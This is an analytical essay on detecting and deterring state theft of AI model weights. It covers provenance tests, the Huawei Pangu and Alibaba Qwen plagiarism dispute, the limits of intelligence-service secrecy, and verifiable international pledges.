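A thief can hide the theft by running the stolen model in private, collecting its answers, and training a new model on them. Zhu and colleagues count a model trained this way as independent because its training starts from its own random weights. The victim would also have no account records to search, because the thief didn't collect the answers through its service. However, the thief would need chips and time to train the new model.

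Some owners could use the order of their model's training data as evidence that it was copied. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests for traces of that order in a suspect's model or text, since an unrelated developer would match it only by chance. The tests are expensive, and a company may not want to reveal what it trained on. The paper suggests showing an outside examiner only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

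### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained on its own chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen was already free to download, so the accusation was about false claims and licence terms, not stolen secrets. Even so, the dispute is the clearest public example of how people argue over whether one model was built from another.

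Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer and compared models by the pattern from the first layer to the last. The patterns for Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model and trained it further. The accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

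Huawei's laboratory replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The laboratory also said it followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused. This answers the point about the copyright notice fairly well, since a developer can borrow another company's code and still train its own weights, but it does not explain the correlation.

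Critics in Chinese developer forums argued that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to prove copying. They had a point, because some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9, and twelve models are a small sample. Yoon and colleagues also could only guess why Pangu splits text into tokens differently from Qwen. Their result is good reason for suspicion, but one of the tests Zhu and colleagues designed for models of different shapes would be more convincing.

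The accusers were also hard to assess. Their paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Alibaba, the supposed victim, had not commented by 7 July. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

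In this case, both sets of weights were public and no spies were involved. If Anthropic accused a Chinese laboratory of using its weights, outsiders would have the weights of only one of the two models. Anthropic could publish a summary like the one Yoon and colleagues use, which has just four numbers per layer, but readers would have to trust that the numbers came from Claude.

### A model that never leaves the intelligence service

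None of these tests works on a model that only an intelligence service can download or query. If Chinese intelligence copied an unreleased American model and used it only to look for software flaws, the company could not compare the copy's weights or study its answers. It might recover some of the attack code, but it could not choose the prompts that produced the code, and a few programs are weak evidence of which model wrote them.

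Even a perfect provenance test could expose a theft only if the stolen model reached the public. If one stolen model in ten eventually did, the test would expose 10% of thefts. The victim would have to detect the rest during the break-in or learn of them from a human source.

Governments often cannot publish evidence from a human source. Suppose an American agency learned of the theft from an officer inside China's Ministry of State Security. Describing what the ministry did with the weights could expose the officer. A provenance test can sometimes solve this problem, but only if there is a product to test. The agency could tell the company which Chinese product to examine, and the company could publish a comparison without mentioning the officer.

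### Inspections built for other purposes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with agreements that would limit AI training: security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The paper covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

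Inspectors could help expose a thief by checking that a developer produced its model in the way it claims, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust. A company that had copied its model would have no genuine training record. It might forge one, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem. A company that had trained a new model on a stolen model's answers would have a genuine record, so inspectors would also have to ask where the training data came from.

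The schemes are much weaker against an intelligence service. Running a stolen model for a few analysts takes far less computing power than training one, so it could fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues cover. Scher and Thiergart's narrow links are designed to let a group of chips keep running a model to answer questions, which is all the service needs. Inspectors might count the chips in a building and confirm that nobody was training a large model on them, yet miss a stolen model running on the same chips.

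Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for many kinds of agreement. They may be less effective at detecting theft, because an intelligence service can limit knowledge of a stolen model to a few officers whose jobs already require secrecy, while a large training project involves many people who might talk. National intelligence would probably be the best of the six methods for finding a stolen model, but relying on it would mean spying on the other side's AI work to enforce a promise not to steal that work.

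Baker and colleagues also say that many of the chip features and monitoring devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Even once they are ready, governments would adopt them to limit training, and finding a stolen model would be a by-product.

### Pledges that could be checked

The easiest promise to check would be one by each government to stop companies on its territory from selling or publishing models built on weights stolen from the other country. The accuser would have to show that the model was derived from its own and that the accuser had never released or licensed the original. It would not need to identify the hackers or prove what their government intended. If the model stayed on sale after that, the other government would have broken its promise.

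If a company had published its weights, the victim could run the test immediately. For a closed model, the two governments could appoint a neutral laboratory to compare both sets of weights and report only the result. Scher and Thiergart describe secure chips that would run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data, though they doubt that existing chips could keep out a determined state. The governments would need to agree on the test and the passing score in advance, to avoid another argument like the one over Pangu. They could also treat a refusal to submit a model as a breach. Baker and colleagues compare this to the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. The test would still not detect a model distilled from a stolen copy.

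The same test could partly verify a promise not to give stolen weights to companies, but only when a company released the model or agreed to submit it. A laboratory that used the weights only for its own research would go undetected.

Governments could check compliance with a duty to guard models without waiting for a theft. Inspectors could confirm that a company limits outgoing data and records who accesses the model weights. American companies are unlikely to want Chinese officials studying their defences, so each government might have to use its own inspectors or accept a neutral auditor.

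Breaches of a ban on distillation through false accounts would also leave evidence, because developers keep records of accounts, payments and requests. A developer could give the Chinese government details of a suspicious network of accounts, and Chinese police could find out who had opened them. The US government could then see whether the network closed or the same operators returned under new names.
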